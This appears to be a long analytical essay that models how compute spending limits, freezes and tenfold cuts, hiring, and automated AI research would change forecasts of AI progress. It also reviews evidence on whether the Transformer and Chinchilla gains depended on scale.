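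The size of this delay is uncertain. An increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 67-fold, which adds 1.8 years to the lead time under the one-year rule. Simply adding that to 2030 gives 2032. The later date requires the delays to accumulate, with each round of investment starting only after the previous round's results are in.

Companies can also build faster than usual or commit money before they see results. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion more. That fits Epoch AI's lead times for data centres, but it suggests that Anthropic doesn't wait for each investment to pay off before making the next.

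Money may become the tighter limit. In a talk that AI Engineer transcribed, Joel Becker, a coauthor of the paper, said he was not an expert in compute forecasts but found the reasons to expect a slowdown fairly strong. According to AI Engineer's summary, he thinks physical limits such as power may be manageable until 2030, but even large technology companies and states cannot keep increasing their spending forever.

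In 2026 Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so for some time their compute can grow faster than the world's supply if they take a larger share of it. But for scaling to continue, the whole build-out would have to accelerate, and the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### The forecast with 2026 spending plans

OpenAI has raised its compute spending plans several times since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a projection of $750 billion by 2030. *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Tom's Hardware) describes a presentation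 with a still higher figure of $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030.

These figures are totals, so estimating yearly spending requires an assumption. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and increases its spending at a steady rate, that spending must grow about 1.64-fold a year to total $856 billion. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.3-fold a year, the rate Barnett uses, compute would grow 2.1-fold a year. That is 55 per cent of the logarithmic growth rate when compute was growing fourfold a year.

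Turning this into dates also requires a trend for the time horizon, and the essay *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives two. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, as it has over the long run, AI agents would reach one-month tasks at the end of 2029. They would reach them at the end of 2027 if it keeps doubling every four months, as it has since 2024.

The table applies the proportionality rule to both trends from the end of 2026. OpenAI's compute still grew at about the old rate that year because its spending tripled. The calculation treats all three totals as covering 2026 to 2030 and assumes that research keeps the same share of compute.

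| Planned total to 2030 | Spending in 2030 | Compute growth, relative to fourfold a year | One-month tasks, long-run trend | One-month tasks, faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $220 billion | 46% | mid-2033 | early 2029 |
| $750 billion | $304 billion | 51% | late 2032 | late 2028 |
| $856 billion | $366 billion | 55% | mid-2032 | late 2028 |
| No slowdown | | 100% | end of 2029 | end of 2027 |

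Raising the planned total by 43 per cent brings one-month tasks forward by only about a year on the long-run trend. The choice of trend changes their date by more than three years.

The delay also depends on when the money is spent. If OpenAI's spending tripled again in 2027, to $150 billion, a total of $856 billion would allow growth of only about 20 per cent a year afterwards. On the long-run trend, this would delay the one-month milestone to early 2034. On the faster trend, agents would reach the milestone before the slowdown began, so there would be no delay.

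OpenAI may also spend less than it plans. The presentation assumes that revenue will rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Even if revenue grows that much, OpenAI will need more outside money, and Tom's Hardware reports that the $122 billion it raised in March could run out in 2028.

The faster trend casts some doubt on the model itself. The model assumes proportionality because compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates. If the time horizon began growing faster in 2024 without a matching rise in compute growth, something else contributed, possibly reasoning models, which came from a new training method.

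### Whether hiring could make up the difference

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues relax one of their assumptions and model algorithmic progress as the product of both researchers and experiment compute. They use a labour exponent of 0.67 and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent rather than 50 per cent.

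At fourfold compute growth, their equation actually gives 43 per cent, or 47 per cent if the labour exponent is 0.33. Continuing to hire at the old rate would therefore do little to protect AI progress from a compute slowdown.

Hiring faster could do more. In continuous yearly rates, the equation for algorithms is

growth of algorithms = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of compute + 0.67 × growth of staff)

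When compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, its continuous rate drops by 0.69, which lowers the expression in brackets by 0.33 × 0.69, or 0.23. To offset this, the continuous growth rate of staff must rise by 0.23 / 0.67, or 0.34, from 0.47 to 0.81. Staff would then have to grow 2.25-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold.

That would restore only the pace of algorithmic progress. Models would still improve more slowly because training compute would grow more slowly. To restore the growth of effective compute, algorithmic progress would also have to make up for the slower growth in training compute, which would require staff to grow about 6.7-fold a year.

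The next table repeats the calculation with a labour exponent of 0.33 and with Ho and Whitfill's faster figure for OpenAI's past staff growth.

| Labour exponent | Staff growth before the slowdown | Staff growth to restore algorithmic progress | Staff growth to restore overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.6× a year | 2.25× | 6.7× |
| 0.67 | 2.3× a year | 3.2× | 9.6× |
| 0.33 | 1.6× a year | 6.5× | 60× |
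| 0.33 | 2.3× a year | 9.4× | 86× |

Only the figures for algorithmic progress in the top two rows look remotely achievable, and only for a short time. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would have about 11,000 after three years if their number grew 2.25-fold a year, compared with 4,000 at the old rate. At 6.7-fold a year, it would have 300,000.

Pay would be a problem well before that. If every laboratory tried to expand at once, and labour supply responded as it does in Epoch AI's GATE model, spending on research labour would have to grow tenfold a year for the labour itself to grow 2.25-fold.

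These results also depend on the Cobb-Douglas function. If experiments are instead a strict bottleneck, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, no amount of hiring would help.

### If AI systems do the research

The main objection to the forecast is that it rules out rapid progress driven by research labour alone. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought argues that AI systems able to do all AI research could plausibly keep accelerating progress even with fixed hardware.

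Whitfill and colleagues don't dispute that this could happen. They call their assumption contestable and say the model applies only while compute is the main constraint, or until self-sustaining software progress begins. In his talk, Becker put the same limit on proportional growth, which he called a reasonable model of business as usual.

This makes the claim easier to defend but also narrower. The 2033 forecast holds only if AI systems don't take over enough research before then to break the link with compute. That assumption is hardest to defend for the most advanced milestones, where the model predicts the longest delays. An agent that can complete a month of software work would probably be useful in AI research too.

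AI research labour could matter even if progress never became self-sustaining. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their number grows with algorithmic efficiency and the compute available to run them. Compute for training, experiments and AI researchers now only doubles each year.

If research were fully automated and the labour exponent were 0.67, algorithms would improve about sixfold a year in the long run. Effective compute would grow 18 per cent faster than before the slowdown, measured as a continuous rate. With an exponent of 0.33, algorithms would improve about 2.6-fold a year and effective compute would grow at 68 per cent of its old rate, so automation would only partly offset the slowdown.

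## Compute growth that stops, and compute cut tenfold

A treaty or a loss of investors might stop the growth of compute, or even take away chips that laboratories already have. In 2026, forecasters used the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* to estimate both effects. In the model, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 made the wait for fully automated programming about four times as long. Cutting a laboratory's compute by nine-tenths made its progress about six times slower than it would have been with its full compute.

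### A freeze in 2027 or 2029

The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace a company's entire programming staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, uses settings that put this milestone in 2030 and superintelligence 16 months later. The table shows what happens if experiment and training compute stop growing.

| Growth of compute | Automated Coder | Wait from the date of the freeze | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
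|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 3 years from 2027, or 1.2 from 2029 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | 12 years | well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 2.2 years | 4 years |

A freeze in 2029 delays the Automated Coder much less, because laboratories would already have most of what they need to build it. If compute grows two- to threefold a year, they would have four to nine times as much compute as in 2027. The later freeze still makes the final stretch to superintelligence about three times as long. That is probably a slight underestimate, because the model leaves out AI systems that design better chips, which would speed up progress without a freeze.

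A short calculation comes close to the model's result for 2027. Based on interviews and polls, the forecasters assume that ten times the experiment compute would raise research effort 2.5-fold, so each extra one per cent of experiment compute adds about 0.4 per cent to research effort. They also estimate that 100 times as much coding labour would double research effort, and they raise this to threefold to allow for other research staff. Each extra one per cent of labour therefore adds about 0.24 per cent.

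The forecasters expect yearly growth in experiment compute to slow from threefold to twofold by 2030, and growth in human labour to slow from twofold to 1.5-fold. Their compute figure is plausible in the short run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's compute grew threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's compute would grow 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2027 if the company reached 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which would fit its own forecast.

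At these rates, compute growth raises research effort by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and labour growth raises it by a factor of about 1.15. Compute therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort, measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute stops growing, research effort continues to grow at only 30 per cent of its former rate.

A freeze in compute growth slows algorithmic progress gradually, because a laboratory keeps its chips and can still run the same experiments. A year later, it has the same number of chips instead of two or three times as many, and it has already found the easiest remaining improvements. The next table applies the law of motion for algorithms to this case, with research effort growing 1.6-fold a year before the freeze.

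| Time after the freeze | Pace of algorithmic progress | Average pace since the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 76% | 87% |
| 2 years | 63% | 78% |
| 5 years | 46% | 63% |
| 12 years | 34% | 49% |
| Long run | 30% | 30% |

Over 12 years, algorithms improve at about half their former pace on average. Training compute stops growing on the first day, and its growth had supplied roughly half of overall progress. Overall progress therefore runs at about a quarter of its old speed, so what used to take three years takes 12. This matches the guess that a compute cap would slow progress to a quarter of its speed, except that here the quarter is an average over the 12 years. In the first year, AI would still progress at more than 40 per cent of its old speed.

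The same calculation works less well for a freeze in 2029. It gives a wait of about 3.5 years for the Automated Coder, while the full model gives 2.2 years. The calculation leaves out AI systems that write code, which by 2029 would do a growing share of the work and would keep improving as algorithms did. The forecasters' freeze also covers only experiment and training compute, so laboratories might still be able to buy chips for running AI programmers.

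According to the forecasters, automation has a smaller effect on the 2027 result because two errors in the short calculation roughly cancel out. AI labour makes a freeze less harmful, but extra programmers are less useful when experiments are scarce. In the version of the model they used, even unlimited coding labour could raise research effort at most 15-fold.

How much AI already adds to coding labour is uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI makes coding twice as fast. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because AI enthusiasts were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of four times.

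A compute freeze slows progress much more in a forecast that gives labour no role. Under the proportionality rule of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon of AI agents would stop growing as soon as compute did. That rule describes the long run. Before then, under the law of motion, algorithms would still improve with constant research effort, but ever more slowly. If experiment compute were the only input and had been growing fourfold a year, algorithms would improve at 42 per cent of their old rate one year after the freeze and at 13 per cent after five years. In the AI Futures calculation, the rate settles at 30 per cent because laboratories keep hiring.

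### Why the date matters so much

The 2039 date rests on an old baseline. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. With that date, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come only 18 months before the milestone instead of three years. Interpolating between the model's two results suggests that the freeze would roughly double the wait, so the Automated Coder would arrive around early 2030.

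Forecasts have moved further since then. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If the update is right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would do little to delay automated programming and would mainly affect what came afterwards.

Another forecaster used part of the model to study attacks on the AI industry and found a similar pattern. He assumed that attacks on the leading laboratory and the chip supply chain would cut the laboratory's present and future compute by 90 per cent. An early attack delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years in both the United States and China. The delay fell to six months if the attack came shortly before superintelligence was due to finish training.

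### What a tenfold cut does to training

Unlike a freeze, a cut immediately reduces the number of experiments. The tenfold calculation applies to all the compute a laboratory uses for research, so experiments, AI researchers and final training runs each get nine-tenths less.

The calculation compares two labs at the same level of capability. The first keeps its compute, the second loses nine-tenths of it, and neither adds chips or staff afterwards. The second takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

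The sixfold slowdown is relative to a better-equipped laboratory whose compute has also stopped growing, so it understates the slowdown relative to ordinary progress. In the 2029 case, a compute freeze alone lengthened the period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1.3 years to four. If a tenfold cut then made that period six times as long, it would last 24 years. This estimate is rough because the tenfold calculation uses a modified version of the model.

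The modification changes how the model calculates capability from training compute. The original multiplies a laboratory's total stock of training compute by the current efficiency of its algorithms. This works well enough while both grow smoothly, but gives strange results when compute suddenly falls.

Modelling the cut as a tenfold drop in the stock exaggerates the slowdown. It implies that the laboratory's best model becomes much less capable overnight, even though the laboratory still has that model and can go on training it.

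Reducing only what the laboratory adds to the stock, instead of the stock itself, would understate the slowdown in its progress, putting it at about half or less. Multiplying the whole stock by the latest efficiency assumes that each new algorithm also improves all the training done before its discovery. The laboratory would then get the full benefit of new algorithms without using any compute to apply them.

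The modified model treats capability as the result of accumulated training. A better algorithm makes each new unit of training compute add more capability but leaves earlier training unchanged. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute can still benefit from the better algorithm, but more slowly.

This estimate treats AI development as a single training run that never ends. In practice, laboratories sometimes have to start from scratch, for example to use a new network design. Starting again is much harder with a tenth of the compute, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger than estimated.

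### Deriving the slowdown

The modified model needs one new equation:

dQ/dt = T × A

- Q is effective training compute accumulated so far, which stands for capability.
- T is the physical compute spent on training each year.
- A is the efficiency of algorithms, as before.

Dividing by Q gives the proportional growth rate of capability, T × A / Q. When T falls tenfold, this rate also falls tenfold at first. It then recovers, because algorithms keep improving while Q hardly grows. With T fixed, the growth rates of capability and algorithms eventually become roughly equal. If g is that common rate, then

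g = T × A / Q, so A = g × Q / T

Now suppose that the laboratory with less compute reaches the same capability, Q, and is progressing N times more slowly. Its growth rate is g/N and its training compute is T/10. Putting these into the equation gives an algorithmic efficiency of

(g/N) × Q / (T/10) = (10/N) × A

If N is 5, for example, the laboratory's algorithms are twice as good as those of its counterpart with more compute when both have reached the same level of capability. It needs better algorithms because it has used less compute, but developing them has used up more of the easy improvements, so further progress is harder.

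The law of motion shows how much harder. Algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E / A^β, where E is research effort. (Here E already includes diminishing returns, so the separate exponent λ is unnecessary.) Suppose the cut divides research effort by f. The growth rate is then lower by a factor of f because of the lost effort, and by a further factor of (10/N)^β because the remaining improvements are harder to find:

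N = f × (10/N)^β

Solving for N gives

N = (f × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

With f = 2.5 and β = 1, N is the square root of 25, or 5. Progress is ten times slower immediately after the cut, then recovers until it is five times slower.

The formula also gives sensible results at the extremes. If improvements never get harder to find, β is zero and the slowdown is f, because the laboratory can eventually make up for its small training runs with better algorithms. If β is very large, algorithms can hardly improve, and progress is ten times slower because training compute has been cut tenfold.

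In simulations with the forecasters' median settings, N ranged from 5.2 to about 6, depending on capability at the time of the cut. The simple formula gives 5, which is close partly because two inaccuracies offset each other.

One of them is that 2.5 is too low for f once AI systems supply abundant research labour. Experiments are then the main constraint, and research effort depends almost entirely on compute. Because of diminishing returns, ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much in the model, so f rises towards 4.5. The table shows the result for both values of f.

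| Value of β | Slowdown if f = 2.5 | Slowdown if f = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5× | 4.5× |
| 0.5 | 4.0× | 5.9× |
| 1 | 5.0× | 6.7× |
| 2 | 6.3× | 7.7× |
| Very large | 10× | 10× |

The other inaccuracy is that β = 1 is probably too high. In the long run, β equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the rate at which algorithms improve. If effort grows 1.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, β is about 0.43. With f = 4.5, the slowdown is then 5.7, close to the published median.

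This relationship also explains why uncertainty about the current pace of algorithmic progress makes the interval so wide. A laboratory with rapid algorithmic progress can recover more easily from a loss of compute. For the same growth in effort, β is about 1.2 and the slowdown is 6.9 if algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, while β is about 0.2 and the slowdown is 5.2 if they improve tenfold a year.

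A tenfold cut two years before the Automated Coder has a smaller effect, with a median slowdown of about a factor of five. Human researchers still do more of the work at that point, and they don't depend on chips in the same way.

### A cut followed by growth

The sixfold slowdown lasts only as long as the laboratory cannot buy more chips. If its compute starts growing again, a cut slows algorithmic progress much less.

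*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of AI regulation in which compute doubles every six months, and the speed of capability research depends on how much compute it gets and how capable existing models are. A laboratory that loses nine-tenths of its research compute could wait about 20 months for its compute to grow tenfold, then follow its old path exactly. The loss therefore delays each milestone by at most 20 months, and by less if the laboratory keeps working in the meantime.

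Compute grows more slowly in the AI Futures calculation, at threefold a year, so it would take 25 months to recover from a tenfold cut. A freeze can do more harm in the long run than a cut, even though it takes away no chips, because a laboratory with frozen compute keeps falling further behind its former path. A laboratory whose compute is cut and then grows at the old rate stays about two years behind.

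The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a cut that would leave companies free to buy chips. From the Automated Coder onwards, companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, most of which they would publish. The remaining 5 per cent could go to making models more capable. The project assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on them would.

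If capability research previously took half of all compute, as in Gan's scenario, the proposal would leave it with a fifth of its former compute. With β = 1 and an elasticity of 0.4, the formula for N gives a slowdown of about threefold if total compute stays fixed. If total compute grows threefold a year, the laboratory would need about 18 months to regain its former research compute.

The AI Futures Project sees it as a weakness that rules of this kind add most of the extra time at lower levels of capability. It would prefer to slow down later, when AI systems are more dangerous but could also help more with safety research.

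### How much research depends on experiment compute

Both AI Futures calculations depend on the elasticity of research effort with respect to experiment compute, which the forecasters put at about 0.40.

Another analyst expects algorithmic progress to become about half as fast if human researchers have a fifth of their present compute, which implies an elasticity of 0.43. He started from the simple assumption that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, which would make progress 2.2 times slower. Survey figures from the AI Futures Project's earlier *AI 2027* work gave a slowdown of almost exactly 2 times.

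He expects a much larger effect once AI systems do all the research, because the laboratory would then lose researchers as well as experiments. He assumes that having a fifth as many AI researchers would by itself make research about 1.5 times slower. This is less than the loss from making every researcher five times slower, because large numbers of researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Together, the smaller number of researchers and the loss of experiments would make progress about 3.3 times slower. He rounds this up to 3.5, partly because a shortage of chips might also force the remaining AI researchers to work more slowly. A 3.5-fold slowdown gives an elasticity of 0.78.

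| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Slowdown with a fifth of the compute | Slowdown with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures calculations | 0.40 | 1.9× | 2.5× |
| Analyst's estimate, human researchers | 0.43 | 2.0× | 2.7× |
| Gan | 0.50 | 2.2× | 3.2× |
| Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI's budget | 0.67 | 2.9× | 4.7× |
| Analyst's estimate, AI researchers | 0.78 | 3.5× | 6.0× |

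These slowdowns are immediate effects on research. They don't include the effect of smaller final training runs, except in Gan's model, where the elasticity covers all the compute used for capability research. His model has no separate equation for algorithms, so a permanent tenfold cut makes capability grow 3.2 times more slowly at any given level. The AI Futures model gives a larger slowdown for the same cut because its laboratory has less compute for training as well as for experiments, and then has to find harder improvements to compensate.

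The agreement among the first three figures is weaker evidence than it seems. The first two both draw on polls by the AI Futures Project, and Gan lists his as an illustrative parameter, not an estimate from data. The budget figure of 0.67 is independent of those polls, but it depends on the assumption that OpenAI divides its money sensibly between researchers and chips.

There is also little reason to expect a constant elasticity. A laboratory that loses a tenth of its chips can drop its least useful experiments, but one that loses nine-tenths would have to drop experiments it considers essential. The forecasters' calculations also leave out scale-dependent methods, whose savings would stop growing when training runs stop growing.

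### Spending the savings on researchers

In both calculations, the laboratory loses compute and gets nothing in return. A laboratory that chose to buy fewer chips could spend the savings on research labour.

To cancel out the effect of a tenfold cut in experiment compute, the extra labour would have to raise research effort 2.5-fold. If e is the elasticity for labour, the laboratory needs m times as much labour, where

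m^e = 2.5

The answer depends on how much 100 times the coding labour would achieve.

| Research effort with 100 times the coding labour | Elasticity for labour | Labour needed to offset the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.24 | 47× |
| 2× | 0.15 | 440× |

These numbers may be too low, because they assume constant elasticities. With the full AI Futures model's central values and a maximum 15-fold gain from unlimited coders, the laboratory would need nearly 8,000 times as much coding labour. That would restore only the pace of algorithmic progress, so if the laboratory had also cut its final training runs, they would still be a tenth of their original size.

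The money saved by cutting experiment compute tenfold could not realistically hire enough researchers to make up for the lost compute. The laboratory in the earlier example spends 80 units on experiment compute and 20 on researchers. Cutting the 80 units to 8 would let it employ 4.6 times as many researchers at the old rate of pay. The cut alone would reduce research effort to 40 per cent of its original level. Hiring the extra researchers would raise that to 58 per cent if the elasticity for labour is 0.24, or to 50 per cent if it is 0.15. If hiring is as difficult as in Epoch AI's GATE model, the laboratory would get only 1.7 times as much labour for the same money, and research effort would be about 45 per cent of its original level.

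With the same elasticities, the earlier transfer of 10 units would still raise research effort by 1 to 4 per cent. As the transfer gets larger, the lost experiments soon outweigh the extra staff.

Hiring could not offset a compute freeze for long either. If compute would otherwise have grown threefold a year, human labour would have to grow about 12-fold a year, instead of twofold, to keep research effort on its old path. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would need about 12,000 after one year and over 150,000 after two.

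These figures may understate what better researchers could contribute, because they are mostly about coding. In the AI Futures model, extra programmers compete for the same chips, but better research taste needs no extra compute. Doubling average taste doubles research effort, no matter how few experiments the laboratory can run.

A 2.5-fold improvement in average taste would therefore make up for a tenfold cut in experiment compute. Under the model's assumptions, a researcher better than 99.9 per cent of colleagues has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. To gain a factor of 2.5, a laboratory would need its typical researcher to be at about today's 99th percentile. One company might come close by recruiting from all the others, but the whole industry could not.

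The model may also understate the effect of the best researchers. It uses the average research taste of the whole staff, although a few senior researchers often decide what everyone else works on. Replacing those few with people who have better taste might improve the choice of experiments without much hiring.

But researchers develop judgement by seeing which experiments work, and what they have learned becomes less relevant as methods change. With a tenth of the experiments, a laboratory's researchers would learn more slowly, so some of the benefit of hiring people with excellent judgement might fade after a few years.

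AI systems might eventually have better research taste than any person. One author's settings for the model give a 38 per cent chance that improvements in AI taste could keep progress accelerating without more compute or better programming. In that case, even a very large cut in compute would only delay the acceleration.

One critic of estimates based on wages thinks researchers matter much more than the AI Futures figures imply. He guesses that doubling Anthropic's research staff would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. Those guesses imply elasticities of 0.58 for labour and 0.24 for compute, so about 2.6 times as many researchers would offset a tenfold cut in compute.

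If he is right, Anthropic is spending its money very badly. He calculates that the ratio of wages to compute spending is about a ninth of what his guesses would justify in a competitive market. He finds the gap strange and suspects that the usual assumptions about wages are wrong. A shortage of good researchers could explain part of the gap, but that shortage would also make it hard to hire 2.6 times as many.

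## Whether the Transformer and Chinchilla could have been found without scale

The forecasts of progress under a compute freeze treat a better algorithm as equally useful in small and large training runs. But two of the biggest advances in language models, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, seem to have saved much more compute in large runs than in small ones. If most past progress was like this, extra researchers with a fixed amount of compute might have achieved much less than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress suggest.

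Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017. The leading design before it, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones at once, an operation called attention. Attention takes a lot of computation, but the work is easy to divide among the many small processors on a modern chip.

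DeepMind built the Chinchilla model in 2022 to test a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. DeepMind found that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI estimated that this discovery was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

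### Measuring the gains at different scales

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that training methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error rate.

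Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order gave a gain of 1.44×, and a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, gave 1.67×. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps the network's signals within a steady range.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains of four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55×, but reversing all four at once removed a gain of only 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, so testing parts one by one exaggerates each one's contribution.

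They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters and roughly 10^17 FLOP. Early and modern Transformers improved at nearly the same rate as they grew, so the newer components saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. Transformers improved faster than LSTMs. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the Transformer's advantage was about 6× at 10^15 FLOP and 28× at 10^17.

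Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from Chinchilla rather than measuring it in an experiment. They assumed DeepMind's rule was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's. By their formula, switching rules reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.4 at 10^22 and about 9 at 2 × 10^23. It is unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule, so the historical gain may have been smaller.

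A revised version of the paper changed several of the numbers.

| Gain in efficiency | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, easier error threshold | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Transformer over LSTM, harder error threshold | 26× | 29× |
| Transformer over LSTM, at 2017 compute levels | 91× | 77× |
| Transformer using Kaplan's rule over LSTM, at 2023 levels | 725× | 352× |
| Switch to Chinchilla, at 2023 levels | 3.7× | 3.7× |
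| All changes together, at 2023 levels | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share due to the Transformer and Chinchilla | 89% | 88% |

The first version of MIT FutureTech's paper attributed 91 per cent of the total efficiency gain to the Transformer and Chinchilla at the 2025 frontier, which the group put at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That share is calculated on a logarithmic scale, where the two advances together multiplied efficiency by about 8,500 and everything else multiplied it by 2.5.

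The large-scale figures are much less certain than the small-scale ones. The 2025 estimate extends a trend to runs about two million times larger than any in the experiments. The revision halved the Transformer's estimated gain at 2023 levels, though the measurements from small runs hardly changed. Gundlach and colleagues also found little research on how to train larger LSTMs well and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

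### Eight years at a fixed scale

Forethought used the first version to compare efficiency gains with and without growth in compute. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If every training run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the same inventions would have raised efficiency only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

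The first version of the paper also mentions a gain of only 20× at 10^18 FLOP. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that the Transformer alone gave a 26× gain in smaller runs, so Forethought's figure seems more consistent with the experiments.

The doubling times depend on the starting date. The baseline LSTM could have been built in 2012, and counting from then gives a doubling time of about 11 months, or about 21 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. With either starting date, holding compute at that level removes half of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale. This matches the rough guess that half of algorithmic progress would be lost if compute stopped growing.

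Even at the fixed scale, most of the gain comes from one invention, the Transformer. If its advantage grows from 6× at 10^15 FLOP to 28× at 10^17, it should be about 60× at 10^18. That leaves about 2.6× for everything else, a doubling time of nearly six years. Chinchilla adds almost nothing, because following either of the two rules wastes about the same amount of compute at that scale.

### Known methods and undiscovered ones

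The 155-fold gain measures how much the methods people discovered help at 10^18 FLOP. It doesn't show what they would have discovered if nobody had been able to train larger models, or how much faster they would have made those discoveries with more colleagues.

The true figure could be lower, because without growing compute researchers might have found some of these methods much later or never. It could also be higher, because few people spent those eight years looking for the best way to use 10^18 FLOP. After 2017 researchers largely stopped improving LSTMs, and the comparison leaves out the later versions that do exist.

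The 100-fold saving on GPT-2 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that larger savings were available at small scale than the MIT experiments counted. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of that saving came from replacing LSTMs. Excluding the part that better data may explain leaves a factor of about 12, which is much more than 2.6, although the comparison is loose because training GPT-2 took far more than 10^18 FLOP.

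Efficiency can appear to grow when nobody discovers anything, which is another reason not to treat measured progress as a rate of discovery. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year with more compute. The model's efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

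In the earlier estimate of the returns to research, λ/β, all measured progress was assumed to come from research effort. If half of that progress came from using known methods in larger runs, λ/β would fall from 0.95 to about 0.48. Doubling research labour would then make algorithms about 12 per cent better in the long run instead of 24.5 per cent. The lead would still be about 2.4 months.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme case, in which even a large improvement in algorithms adds little capability until there is enough training compute to make use of it. They think the MIT results conclusively show that the usual practice of multiplying algorithms by compute is wrong. "Conclusively" seems too strong because the largest effects come from extrapolation, but the gap between LSTMs and Transformers did widen within the range the researchers tested.

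### Whether small experiments would have been enough

A small experiment was enough to show that the Transformer was promising. In the original translation tests, the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, or about an hour on one H100 running at full speed. It beat an English-to-German system that had taken 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, more than 20 times as much.

Forethought argues that larger experiments make such discoveries easier, because a researcher can make more mistakes and still see the benefit. Suppose the first attempt at a Transformer wastes nine-tenths of its compute through poor settings. At 10^15 FLOP, where a good Transformer has a 6× advantage over an LSTM, this one would look worse than the LSTM. At 10^18 FLOP, it would still be about six times better. Forethought expects that somebody would have noticed the Transformer soon after training runs became large enough, and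 concludes that it would be difficult to hold back algorithms while compute grows.

Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with an older optimiser and large batches of text. A team that happened to choose those settings might have given up on the design. In speech recognition, earlier work had found LSTMs more efficient than Transformers in small models, so small tests in that field could have misled researchers.

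Extra researchers could make up for some of this by trying more settings and by training models of several sizes to see which design improves faster. The MIT team detected the Transformer's steeper improvement with runs of up to about 10^17 FLOP, each of which would take an H100 less than two minutes at full speed. But the team already knew which design had won. Researchers in 2016 would have had to test many candidates this way, and small errors in the measured rate of improvement become large when extrapolated to much bigger runs.

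Chinchilla is a different case. It corrected a rule that Kaplan and colleagues had got wrong partly because their models were small. But later researchers also blamed leaving some parameters out of the count and using the same warm-up period at the start of training for every model, neither of which had much to do with a shortage of chips. A larger team might have caught those mistakes without more compute, but it would have had little reason to look, because correcting the rule saves less than a fifth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP.

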